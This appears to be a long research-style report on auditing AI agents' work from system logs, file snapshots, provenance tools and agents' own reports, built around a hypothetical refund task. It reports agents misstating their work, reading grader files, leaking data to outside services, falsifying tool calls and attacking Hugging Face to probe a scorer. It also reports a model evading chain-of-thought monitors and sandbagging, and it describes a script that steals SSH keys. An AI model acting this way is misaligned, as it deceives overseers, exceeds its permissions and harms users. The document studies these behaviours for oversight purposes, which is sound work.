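| Installing software packages | 55,610 | 1,243 | 480 |
| Writing and compiling a program | 3,229 | 137 | 24 |
| Logging in to a file server | 3,126 | 97 | 5 |

Almost every session had at least 3,000 events, whatever the user did, so most of the entries from the login session contain little information about the login.

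The same entry can also mean different things. An agent might set a complaint's status to "closed" because it solved the customer's problem, or because the customer stopped replying. The database logs the same row change in both cases. If 90% of the closed complaints at a company were resolved, a program that always writes "resolved" will be right 90% of the time, but it will misdescribe every abandoned complaint. To tell the two cases apart, the program needs another record, such as a refund or the last message to the customer.

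Zeng and colleagues give an example in which an employee steals a document by copying `secret.txt` to `Pro2.c`, running a compiler on it and uploading it to GitHub. The employee uses the same tools for ordinary programming. WATSON could tell the theft from real work because the compiler failed, so no data flowed from the source file to a finished program. That clue would have been missing if the employee had hidden the secret in a comment inside a working program.

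### Removing noise

The first step is to remove routine entries. In the refund example, these could include changes to the user's browser cache, updated access times, and temporary files that the package manager created and deleted.

WATSON removes two kinds of event. Redundant events, such as writes to a temporary file that only one process ever uses, don't affect how data moves between programs. "Mundane" events occur in the same order every time a program performs an action. For example, the text editor vim saves the user's place in a file called `.viminfo`. WATSON finds mundane events by comparing many runs of a program and extracting the longest sequence they share.

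It then gives each remaining event e a weight,

w(e) = log(S / S_e),

where S is the number of sessions and S_e is the number that contain the event. An event that occurs in all 1,000 sessions has a weight of log 1, or zero. One that occurs in a single session has a weight of about 6.9, using natural logarithms.

These rules make sense for telling activities apart, because something that happens in every installation can't distinguish one installation from another, but they are risky for checking an agent's work. If the package manager writes to its settings file during every installation, WATSON would treat the write as mundane. But the file might contain the package manager's download address, and changing it would affect every later installation. The log entry for that change would look the same as the entry for a harmless write, because it contains only the program, the operation and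 the path.

Grouping routine entries is safer than deleting them. *SmartGuard* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a later system for detecting attacks, groups routine file events into lists of reads and writes. The lists stay in the program's graph of events, but its text summaries omit the individual events, so a person who reads only the summary would still miss the settings file.

For an agent's work, the filter should probably never hide changes to settings, access keys or programs that run at startup. It can show everything else as counts that the reader can expand, such as "300 changes to the browser cache". The list of hidden locations also needs protection, since an agent that can edit it could hide its own changes.

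### Grouping entries and finding the net change

The next step is to group related entries, and the best way to do this is by identifier. Transaction 81520 connects the order to the loyalty points, YoloFS's markers separate file changes by command, and a trace id can connect the gateway's calls to the provider's refunds if the provider stores the id.

Without an identifier, a program has to use weaker evidence. The system described in *cotomi Act* (2026), which learns office work by watching someone's browser, starts a new group after a period of inactivity. If an agent waited an hour for a slow payment, this method could split one task in two. WATSON instead follows data forwards in time from each file or network connection. It stops at programs such as Firefox, which would link too many unrelated events. *LogKernel* (2022), which describes a competing system, objects that these stopping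 points split complete activities into pieces.

The program can then reduce each group to a net change. For a row or file, this means comparing the first state with the last. Refunds have to be added up instead, because each one moves money. The two $48 refunds have the same order and amount, so a program that removes duplicates by comparing those fields would report only one. *cotomi Act* discards repeated observations of the same site to save space, which is reasonable for screenshots but would be a serious mistake for payments. Emails don't cancel out either, so if an agent sends a wrong message and then a correction, the customer has received two emails.

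After grouping, the refund example should produce seven statements, each with links to its raw records:

| Statement | Raw records to link | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The provider made a $48 refund | Ledger entry and gateway call 17 | The program discards the call as a failure because it has no answer |
| The provider made another $48 refund | Ledger entry and gateway call 18 | The program removes it as a duplicate |
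| Order 4182 changed from "paid" to "refunded" | Database position 0/5A21C08 | The program describes it as a full refund |
| The customer's points fell from 620 to 500 | Database position 0/5A21D40 | The program drops it because no tool call requested it |
| The email service accepted one email to the customer | Audit log entry at 10:15:20 | The program writes that the customer received it |
| `labels.py` changed | Old and new versions of the file | The program writes that the agent fixed it |
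| The package manager's settings file changed | Old and new versions, and the trace of the installation command | The program removes it as noise |

The links let a reader check a doubtful statement without searching the full logs. They work only while the raw records exist, so the shop should keep those records for at least as long as the statements.

### Hand-written rules

Some of these statements still use the terms of the database. To get from a changed status to "refunded in part", a program needs to know how the shop handles refunds. A developer can supply this knowledge as rules. If C is the original charge and R is the total refunded, a rule for orders marked "refunded" could be:

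- If R = C, write "refunded in full".
- If 0 < R < C, write "refunded in part" and give both amounts.
- If R = 0, write "marked as refunded, but no money returned".

For order 4182, R is $96 and C is $120, so the program would write "refunded in part ($96 of $120)". A rule that read only the status would write "refunded" and hide the $24 shortfall.

Rules always give the same result for the same records, so developers can test them on known cases. But someone has to write rules for each application and update them when it changes. Zeng and colleagues consider this reliance on experts a bottleneck, and wrote WATSON largely to reduce it. Rules also can't label a pattern that nobody expected, so the program should list unmatched changes separately instead of dropping them.

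Rules can also produce simple sentences without detailed knowledge of an application. *DMFI* (2025) describes a system for detecting threats from employees. The system groups events by time and device and fills in a template with when, where, what and which object. The template has no "who" because the system has already sorted the events by user. With agents, the "who" is often uncertain, so the sentence should name the account and the evidence that connects it to the agent.

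### Behaviour abstraction

WATSON tries to find activities without expert rules. It breaks each event into three parts, such as (`cc1`, read, `a.c`), where `cc1` is part of a compiler. It then represents each part as a list of numbers, which it adjusts until, for the events in the log,

program + operation ≈ object.

If `cc1` reads both `a.c` and `b.c`, the two files end up with similar numbers, so WATSON can treat them as the same kind of file despite their different names. It adds up the weighted numbers for all the events in each group and compares the groups' totals. Groups with a similarity of at least 0.85 form a cluster, and WATSON picks the most typical group in each cluster as the representative pattern.

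Zeng and colleagues tested WATSON on 5,280 sessions covering 25 activities, including eight simulated attacks. For each activity, they took the pattern from one session and used it to look for the activity in the others. The average F1 score was 92.8%. WATSON missed 4 of the 80 sessions with attacks and wrongly flagged 2 of the 5,200 without them.

The lowest scores, about 65%, were for two users who edited a program and uploaded it to a server. WATSON confused them because one used vim and the other vi, a nearly identical editor. For most purposes that is hardly an error, since both users did the same thing. The scores therefore depend heavily on which activities the researchers count as different.

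The scores would probably be lower for agents. The researchers chose the similarity threshold that gave the best results in their experiments, and their users repeated each everyday task 150 times. An agent may solve the same problem differently each time, or do something that matches no earlier pattern.

WATSON also doesn't name the activities it finds. An analyst has to look at each representative pattern and decide whether to call it "compiling a program" or "stealing a file". de Leoni and Dundar (2019), in *From Low-Level Events to Activities*, faced the same problem with 335,655 events from a website. They split the events into sessions, clustered the sessions and displayed the clusters on a heat map to help a person name them. Because one name covers a whole cluster, this saves a lot of work when the same activity occurs often, but little on a task that an agent performs once.

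SmartGuard adds a language model that classifies a group of events as harmless or as a type of attack. Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 score of about 96% across nine types. When they left three of the types out of training and tested only whether the model could tell that each group was an attack, the average F1 score for those three was about 89%. But they used the dataset's answer key to choose some of the programs and files that SmartGuard treats as important, which may have raised the scores.

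SmartGuard's model received both a text summary of the events and a numerical representation of how they were connected. In a test on three attacks, its F1 score was about 10 points lower with the text alone. A person who reads only a summary may miss some of the same information. WATSON's and SmartGuard's scores both measure whether the program put a session or group of events in the right category, not how often a written statement about the events is true.

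### Summaries by a language model

A language model can turn records into sentences without a separate rule for every case. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, found that most summarisers follow a "structure-then-generate" pattern. A program first organises the entries by time, component or severity and selects the important ones, and the model then writes the account. The account can't include anything the selection step removed, so even a good model would miss the settings file if a noise filter had discarded it.

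The model can also misdescribe what it receives. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, had three models describe the same 268 code changes and checked the descriptions by hand. They classed between 14.2% and 21.6% of the descriptions, depending on the model, as containing hallucinations, mostly because the descriptions contradicted the change. For example, one model wrote that a change fixed a recovery feature for version 3 of a protocol, when the new code added support for versions below 3. The researchers could not judge another 5.6% to 16.4% without checking facts about the project.

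When the models wrote code review comments, the hallucination rate was 42.8% to 47.0%. Finding a problem requires more inference than describing a change, so a statement like "the agent broke the label script" is likely to be less reliable than one like "the agent changed line 12".

These models were small (at most 8 billion parameters), and current frontier models are probably much more accurate. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector, which uses a frontier model, did well at checking claims against trajectories. But checking a given claim is a different task from deciding what belongs in a summary, so this result doesn't provide an error rate for summaries.

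Automatic scores are a poor substitute for checking the facts. Liu and colleagues tested 26 ways to detect hallucinations, including measures of the model's confidence. For descriptions of code changes, the best single method had a ROC-AUC of 61.7%, which is the chance that it ranks a random false description as more suspicious than a random accurate one. Guessing would score 50%. Combining methods raised the score to 75.3%.

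**Links to the raw entries make some errors easier to catch.** AgentLoupe sends all events that share a label to a language model, which returns its findings along with the events that support each one. In the test with the malicious scheduled job, the model estimated its own confidence in its analysis at 0.95, but Bao and colleagues say the analyser's accuracy still needs measuring.

A program can check whether each cited entry exists and whether the amounts match. This would catch an invented refund but not an omitted one. In the refund example, ordinary code should therefore calculate the total of $96 and list all seven changes before the model writes anything. The program can then reject any summary that omits a change.

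Longer tasks make omissions more likely. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits, but worse at summarising a pull request with several commits. A manager could therefore get a more reliable account from seven short statements than from one paragraph that combines them.

### The agent's description as a label

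Agents often describe their own work in commit messages, pull request descriptions and comments in scripts. The agent may know what a change was for, but using its description to name an effect puts the agent's claim into the finished record. For example, if the agent calls its edit to `labels.py` "Fix label script" and the conversion copies that phrase, the record will agree with the agent's report. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both statements came from the same model.

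Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 descriptions by five coding agents with the code changes. They scored each description as

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The first part compares the description's length with the amount of code that changed. The second checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions changed, and the third checks whether the description's wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

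Only 1.7% of the descriptions fell below this limit, but the true share of misleading descriptions is probably higher. In a sample checked by hand, the researchers' score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches. It also can't detect a specific false detail, such as a wrong refund limit, in a description that otherwise fits the code. This may partly explain why 1.7% is so far below the 37% of agents' reports in which Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim.

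The researchers then classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly mismatched. The agent claimed changes it had not made in 45.4% of them and understated its changes in 22.0%. Another 18.8% were incomplete or contained generic text. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some agents may have written their descriptions before doing the work.

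*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared descriptions with code changes on one measure of similarity in meaning. Agents scored an average of 0.936, slightly above the 0.929 for people. These scores are limited evidence of accuracy, because a description can be about the right subject and still be false. For example, "refunds one item" and "refunds two items" would probably score almost the same. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar method for finding mismatches, only about 8% of the descriptions it flagged in their sample were clear mismatches.

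The agent's description is more useful as a hypothesis to test. The label "refunded $48 for the damaged item" implies that the ledger has exactly one refund of $48 for the order. The ledger shows two, so the label is wrong about the total. The ledger can't confirm that the refund was "for the damaged item", so that claim needs other evidence.

A language model that sees the agent's description first may look for entries that fit it and pass over the rest. It could instead describe the changes from the raw records before comparing its descriptions with the agent's. The agent's account can still help in that comparison. Zheng and colleagues report that in AgentSight's test with a malicious web page, the second model recognised the attack partly because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

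Whatever name the program uses, it should store the agent's description in a separate field and mark its source. A reader can then see that "edited `labels.py`" came from a comparison of files and "fixed the label script" came from the agent.

### Wanted, correct or never done

Even when the conversion is perfect, someone has to compare the change with the user's request and the shop's policy to tell whether anyone wanted it. The statement "the customer lost 120 loyalty points" is accurate whether the shop meant to take back points for the whole order or only for the damaged item.

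The record alone is also not enough to establish whether a change was correct. To find out whether `labels.py` now works, the shop would have to run it on a real order and inspect the label. A rule could include the result of this test, but someone must first decide what a correct label looks like.

Work that the agent never did leaves no change to convert into a statement about the task. If the agent had forgotten to email the customer, the email service would have had no event, and the list of effects would have been one line shorter. A checklist based on the user's four requests would reveal that omission, but not the omission of a step that only the agent had planned, such as checking whether the first refund had gone through before trying again.

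## What only the agent can tell

The shop's records would not show why the agent in the refund example retried the refund without first checking whether the original had gone through. The agent may have decided against checking or never thought of it, and the payment ledger would be the same in both cases. To find out, the shop would have to rely on what the agent wrote in its report or in its reasoning during the work.

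### Purposes, choices and doubts

Very different purposes can lead to the same recorded effect. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that had already retrieved the correct data, then uploaded them to a public text-sharing site without permission, solely to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A network log could show the upload, but an agent that meant to leak the data could leave the same entry. Knowing the purpose helps prevent a repeat, because a tool that can cite local files would remove the first agent's reason for the upload but not the second's.

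Requests also leave room for interpretation. The user asked the agent to fix `labels.py`, which could mean stopping an error or correcting the layout of the labels. Comparing the old and new versions would not show which problem the agent thought it was solving. The agent may also have assumed, for example, that 03/04/2026 on an order means 3 April. A programmer might spot this assumption in the code, but most users would learn of it only if the agent reported it.

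A finished result can leave out the agent's doubts and how little evidence it had. In a task that Bühler and colleagues use as an example, an agent had to find the invented entries in a list of scholarly references. It suspected three with odd-looking identifiers. Crossref returned only loose matches for them, the agent found no titles in the results of a general web search, and a script for searching Google Scholar failed to run. The agent then wrote the three titles to an answer file, which passed all nine of the task's tests.

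Work that an agent deliberately leaves undone is even harder to find. If the agent saw an old return address in `labels.py` and left it alone because the user hadn't mentioned it, the file would look the same as if the agent had never seen it. Reports seldom cover such decisions. Only about 5% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from agents' reports were about something the agent had not done.

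The agent may also know about effects in places that nobody thought to monitor. In another case Bühler and colleagues describe, agents building a spreadsheet together could not read one another's files. So they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service, although their instructions allowed only local files. Snapshots of the agents' folders would not include the copy on the host's server. If the agents named the service in their report, the user could at least try to have the copy deleted.

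### What someone can check

The assumption about dates is fairly easy to check. If another order has the date 25/04/2026, the day must come first. Only 144 of the year's 365 dates have a day number of 12 or lower, so if five orders came from random days, the chance that all five dates were ambiguous would be

(144/365)⁵ ≈ 0.01.

The dates on a single week's orders might all be ambiguous, and someone would then have to compare them with the dates in the database. Either check could show whether the assumption was true, but not whether the agent made it while writing the code or only thought of it when writing the report.

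Records and tests also can't establish whether the agent had doubts or how it interpreted the request. The gateway log can confirm that the first refund call timed out, which would be a good reason for doubt, but not that the agent had any. Running the old script can show whether it crashed, but not whether the agent took "fix" to mean stopping the crash.

The agent's motives are even harder to check. If the agent wrote that it retried the refund to save the customer from waiting, no ledger or log could confirm that reason. An investigator could only check whether the agent's other actions were consistent with it.

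### Explanations written after the work

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the agent may still have its earlier reasoning in its context, but it has no log of the computation that led to each action. An agent that never knew about the loyalty-points trigger could still give a plausible reason for the lost points, such as the shop's refund policy.

An explanation can also be accurate about the purpose of a change and wrong about its effect. Yang and colleagues describe a user who reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent found that its code discarded every command for creating a table, because each one began with a comment. The agent had probably described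 its intention correctly, but the tables did not exist.

### Reasoning written during the work

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that this reasoning can help investigators find the cause of an incident. In one of its examples, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping unit tests, which are small automated checks of code.

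Because this reasoning comes before the action, the model can't have invented it to justify the result, but it may still be incomplete or misleading. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier studies in which models' written reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers.

Users often see very little of an agent's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data contained any separate reasoning, and the median entry was 40 characters long, or about seven words. They take this as a sign that the entries were summaries. Some providers encrypt the reasoning, as OpenAI does with Codex, so an investigator may need the provider's help after a serious incident.

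Reasoning is better evidence if the model can't easily disguise it. In mid-2025, researchers including several from OpenAI called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, according to Gizmodo. In *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, Bishop (2026) gave a reassuring account of an OpenAI study from March. In the study, 13 models mostly failed when told to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as without certain words or only in lowercase letters.

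That reassurance lasted about six months. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The trade publication Forkast puts the control scores at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

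OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, which a user asking for a refund would not do. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests. It defines monitorability as how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the reasoning contains. Astra's reasoning may therefore reveal less in ordinary work too.

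OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the system that raised the flags relied on the models' reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less. Finding no sign of doubt or a bad motive in Astra's reasoning is weaker evidence that there was none than it would be with earlier models. An explicit admission would still be useful evidence.

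### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July by combining its own logs with some it had recovered from an outside machine they had used. According to the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to test problems and solutions. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions.

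According to Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, every destructive command to cloud services in the logs used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Carreira concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is plausible, but an agent that wanted to test its permissions without attracting attention might have used the same setting.

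METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had much more of the agents' own text. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

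The agents' reasoning explains why stolen answers would not have been enough. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had already worked out how to produce answers the test would accept, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, a check OpenAI had not set up. A log of downloads could not reveal this mistaken belief, since an agent looking for solutions and one looking for clues about the scorer might download the same dataset.

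METR used a language model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in solutions or records of other test runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR considers the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want another run's record to learn about scoring. Hugging Face's inference was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. OpenAI describes the agents' goal as "solving the evaluation tasks", which is general enough to cover both motives.

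The reasoning also contained things the agents knew or decided not to do. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It consulted the other agents, one objected, and it sent nothing, so an email log would not show that it had considered asking. METR's search found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none did.

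### How confident METR was

The agents' reasoning is worth taking seriously here because they wrote it during the work and much of it was incriminating. Many were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, because they thought the scorer would read it, but they didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. Some also risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer, which fits the motive they described. They were less candid in text meant for outsiders. For example, one agent labelled a malicious code change as temporary diagnostics.

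METR nevertheless called its answers preliminary. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, and the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The team also had no time to check the classification of the 100 agents in detail.

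About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed subtler ones. It estimated that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. The transcripts also contained references to files that agents had exchanged through outside services, which the message-board data did not cover.

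METR could not question or rerun the internal research model behind the other 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. With access, researchers could have told new agents that nobody would read their transcripts and checked whether they still attacked a simulated Hugging Face. This would have tested whether the supposed motive affects the model's behaviour, but it could not have confirmed why any particular agent joined in July. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

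### A report that leaves the changes to the records

Often only the agent can say why it made a change, but system records are usually a better source for what changed. In the report, a program could therefore list the changes from system records, and the agent could add why it made them, how it interpreted the request, what it assumed, what it was unsure of, what it left undone, and what it changed that the records might miss.

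The order in which they write these parts matters:

1. The agent writes its part before it sees the list of changes.
2. The program adds the list.
3. The program asks the agent about any change it has not mentioned, and marks the answers as later explanations.

If the agent saw the list of recorded changes before writing its report, it could make up a purpose for the lost loyalty points. If it writes the report first and doesn't mention the points, the shop has some evidence that the agent may not have known about the loss.

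Each statement should also come with its evidence. For the refund, an honest report could include these entries:

| Statement | Written by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The provider made two refunds of $48 | Program | Two ledger entries |
| The customer lost 120 loyalty points | Program | Database transaction 81520 |
| "I retried the refund because the first call timed out" | Agent | The gateway log confirms the timeout; the reason is the agent's word |
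| "I assumed that the day comes first in dates" | Agent | The agent's word; nobody has checked the order dates |
| "I did not run any tests" | Agent | The operating-system trace contains no test program |
| "I left the old return address because you didn't mention it" | Agent | The lines are unchanged; the reason is the agent's word |

The program should fill in the evidence column where it can, because agents sometimes cite real evidence that doesn't support their claims. For example, an agent may cite a health check of the old release for a claim about the new one. Yang and colleagues cite Hasan and Biswas, who recommend tying agents' status reports to command traces, file differences and checks of the environment.

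Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list several tools that link agents' claims to evidence, including one that links each claim to a tool output as the agent writes it. Their review of related work includes no test of a report written partly by the agent and partly from system records, so the benefits of such a report remain unproven.

Related experiments suggest caution. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to explain the scope of their file reviews, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Asking for omissions was clearly not enough, though it may have helped somewhat, as there was no comparison group without the request. In user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise, an interface designed to help people find agents' errors raised users' confidence more than their accuracy. An evidence column could have the same effect if users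 see that it is filled in but don't read it.

A required section for doubts could also fill up with generic warnings that hide the important one about the refund. It would be better to ask only for doubts that might change what the user does next. Researchers could test the format by giving people ordinary and divided reports on tasks with known errors, then comparing how many errors people find with each kind of report and how long they take.

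## Which kinds of effect each record catches

When an agent's report omits an effect, the kind of effect largely determines whether another record shows it. For example, comparing file system snapshots would show that a file was deleted, but not that one was read.

The table below therefore sorts effects by the property that determines which records show them. "Yes" means the record normally contains direct evidence in the systems it covers, and "partly" means the evidence is incomplete or depends on some condition. The answers apply when each record was running before the agent started and the file snapshots were taken just before and just after the task.

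| Kind of effect | Agent's report | Gateway log | File snapshots | Operating-system trace | Database log | Audit log | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change, such as an edited file | Partly: agent may omit it | Partly: the request, not the result | Yes: old and new contents | Partly: file opened, not its contents | Yes: changed rows | Partly: if the service logs that action | No: covers only money |
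| Change later undone, such as a temporary file | Partly: agent may omit it | Partly: calls that pass through it | No: the snapshots match | Yes: creation and deletion | Yes: each committed change | Partly: if the service logs both steps | Partly: a charge and its refund |
| Reading or disclosure | Partly: agent may omit it | Partly: reads through the gateway | No: no file changes | Partly: file and host, not the data sent | No: queries change no rows | Partly: if the service logs reads | No: no money moves |
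| Message to an outsider | Partly: agent may misstate it | Partly: the request, not delivery | No: no file needs to change | Partly: a connection, not the text | No: another service sends it | Yes: sender and recipient | No: no money moves |
| Payment or commitment | Partly: agent may miss a duplicate | Partly: unclear after a timeout | No: the ledger is elsewhere | Partly: a connection, not the amount | Partly: if the shop stores it | Partly: some new subscriptions | Partly: charges, not free trials |
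| Delayed effect, such as a scheduled job | Partly: the plan, not the result | Partly: the original request | Partly: the script, not its later output | Partly: if its link to the agent survives | Partly: the change, not its cause | Partly: the event, not its cause | Partly: the charge, not its cause |
| Action claimed but never taken | No: it contains the claim | Partly: the call may have gone elsewhere | Partly: tests may change no files | Yes: no such program started | Yes: the row is unchanged | Partly: entries can be missing | Yes: no such payment |

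An effect can belong to more than one kind. If an agent uploads a customer list to a public website, it discloses the list and leaves a lasting copy on someone else's server.

No row has a "yes" for the agent's report, but the report can include effects on systems that nobody monitored. The harness's trajectory would have entries similar to the gateway log's, except that it also contains the shell commands and file edits that bypass a gateway.

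In the refund example, the agent's report has four important gaps or errors, and the best evidence for each is in a different record. The payment ledger shows the second refund, the database log shows the lost loyalty points, the file snapshots show the changed settings, and the operating-system trace shows that no tests ran.

### Unrequested activity behind passing tests

Many agent benchmarks check only the final result, so they can miss activity that leaves the result intact. Bühler and colleagues measured how often this happened in 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies written guidance and helper scripts with each task. They ran Codex three times per task with each of three models: GPT-5.6-terra, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Their monitor summarized each run as counts of commands started, files read or written, and hosts contacted.

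All three runs passed the benchmark's tests in 88 of the 231 combinations of task and model. Two of the researchers read the monitor's reports on those runs and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 combinations (18%). In 6 of those 16, all with DeepSeek, the agent read the files used to grade its work. In 15 of the 88 (17%), the agent ignored some or all of the supplied guidance or took the result from the benchmark's own solution.

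A combination counted if any of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs with unrelated activity could be from 6% to 18%. The researchers also defined "unrelated" broadly. They flagged the agent that searched the web while looking for invented references in a bibliography, which seems a reasonable way to do the task.

These percentages measure only what the tests missed. The trajectory did contain that web search as a command, along with the agent's reason for it. The researchers consulted the trajectory when they could not tell from the monitor's report what an agent was trying to do.

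The trajectory recorded less about what happened inside scripts. For the failed Google Scholar script in the same run, it contained only the command and an error message, while the system calls showed that the script never contacted a host or opened any of the task's files.

That gap is harmless when a search fails, but it could hide a theft. Bühler and colleagues describe a script that uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then runs the check the agent wanted. The trajectory contains one successful command, but the system calls show a program opening a private key and connecting to an unfamiliar host.

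### Finding the unusual run

The monitor's counts can also help someone find an unusual run without reading every log. For one type of resource (commands, files or hosts), let p_a(r) be the share of run a's activity that involved resource r. The similarity of runs a and b is

sim(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r)),

where the sums cover every resource in either run. The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the runs have no resource in common.

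In the bibliography task, all three runs with GLM passed the tests. The commands in the first two runs had a similarity of 0.67, but those in the third, which included the web searches, had a similarity of 0.36 to each of them. In 92.2% of comparisons across all tasks and models, repeated runs of one task were more similar than groups that included runs of a different task. Comparing runs can't flag something the agent does every time, because the runs would still look alike.

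Using several types of resource made the comparison more reliable. With GPT-5.6-terra, file activity alone failed to separate 12 of the 77 tasks from a very different task, and commands alone failed on 8. Commands, files and hosts together failed on 4.

Bühler and colleagues also checked system calls against fixed rules, using five attacks that an outsider could hide in an agent's guidance files. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. The rules flagged 14 of those and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. In all four missed runs, a script added a malicious address to the project's Git settings. The agent never sent any code to that address, so no harm had happened yet, and the rules allowed edits in the folder that was changed. A file comparison that included Git's settings would have shown the new address.

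None of the 12 timing comparisons described earlier showed a statistically significant slowdown (p ≥ 0.16), but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

### Judging from the trajectory or from the changed system

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two kinds of evidence more directly, using language models to judge whether an agent had caused harm. The trajectory judge received the user's instruction, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The state judge received none of these, but could inspect the changed system with read-only tools. Both judges used the same model and the same definition of harm.

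The episodes came from three sets of tests. Two sets, from a collection called DecodingTrust, involved harms such as copying private files or stealing card details from a browser, and a separate check established whether the harm had occurred. The third, OS-Harm, consisted of 150 episodes of agents using a computer, which people had labelled as harmful or harmless. The table shows who caught the 127 harms on which both judges gave a verdict:

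| Tests | Both judges | State judge only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

In one episode that only the state judge caught, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed that the agent had written a card, but not that it had replaced one.

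Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught were in OS-Harm. In these eight, the agent obeyed an instruction it should have refused but left the system unchanged, so inspecting the system afterwards could not reveal the attempt.

Two of the harms that both judges missed show other limits of inspecting the final state. In one case, a keylogger had not yet taken effect when the state judge looked. In the other, the agent had deleted a file, and the state judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the task would have shown the difference. The trajectory contained the deletion command, but the trajectory judge didn't treat it as harmful, so a judge can miss a harm even when it has the evidence.

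The state judge also raised more false alarms. It flagged 14 of the 86 OS-Harm episodes labelled harmless, compared with 6 for the trajectory judge. Some of these false alarms might have been real harms, because the people who labelled the episodes worked from the trajectories.

Even when the final state shows the harm, readers may need the trajectory to understand the agent's conduct. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, includes a database script with hidden commands that delete two tables. GPT-5.4 ran the script, then inspected it, recognised the loss and stopped. Ling-flash-2.0 also ran the script, but then ran it again and assumed that nobody had set up the tables yet. Both agents lost the tables, so the database alone would not show which one had understood what happened.

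### Excuses in the record

The trajectory includes text that could make a harmful action sound acceptable. Setia and colleagues tested this with two tasks, changing the wording of the prompt while keeping the agent's command and its effect the same. They ran each task three times with each of five wordings, for a total of six runs per wording.

The agent's own account had no clear effect on the trajectory judge, although the researchers describe the results as evidence that an agent's "self-exculpatory language" can sway it. With a minimal request for a report, the trajectory judge caught the harm in 3 of 6 runs. It caught the harm in 4 of 6 when the prompt asked the agent to confirm that it had complied with its instructions, and in 1 of 6 when the researchers added an introduction saying that the action was authorised. This drop could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The state judge caught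 the harm in all 30 runs, and the wording could not have affected it directly because it was not shown the wording.

The trajectory judge's explanations give some further support. The judge missed 31 harms in the file-system and browser tests, and in 27 of those cases its explanation described the action as authorised, routine or in line with instructions. This doesn't prove that the judge relied on those reasons, since it mentioned an authorised environment about as often when it correctly identified harm (54%) as when it missed it (55%).

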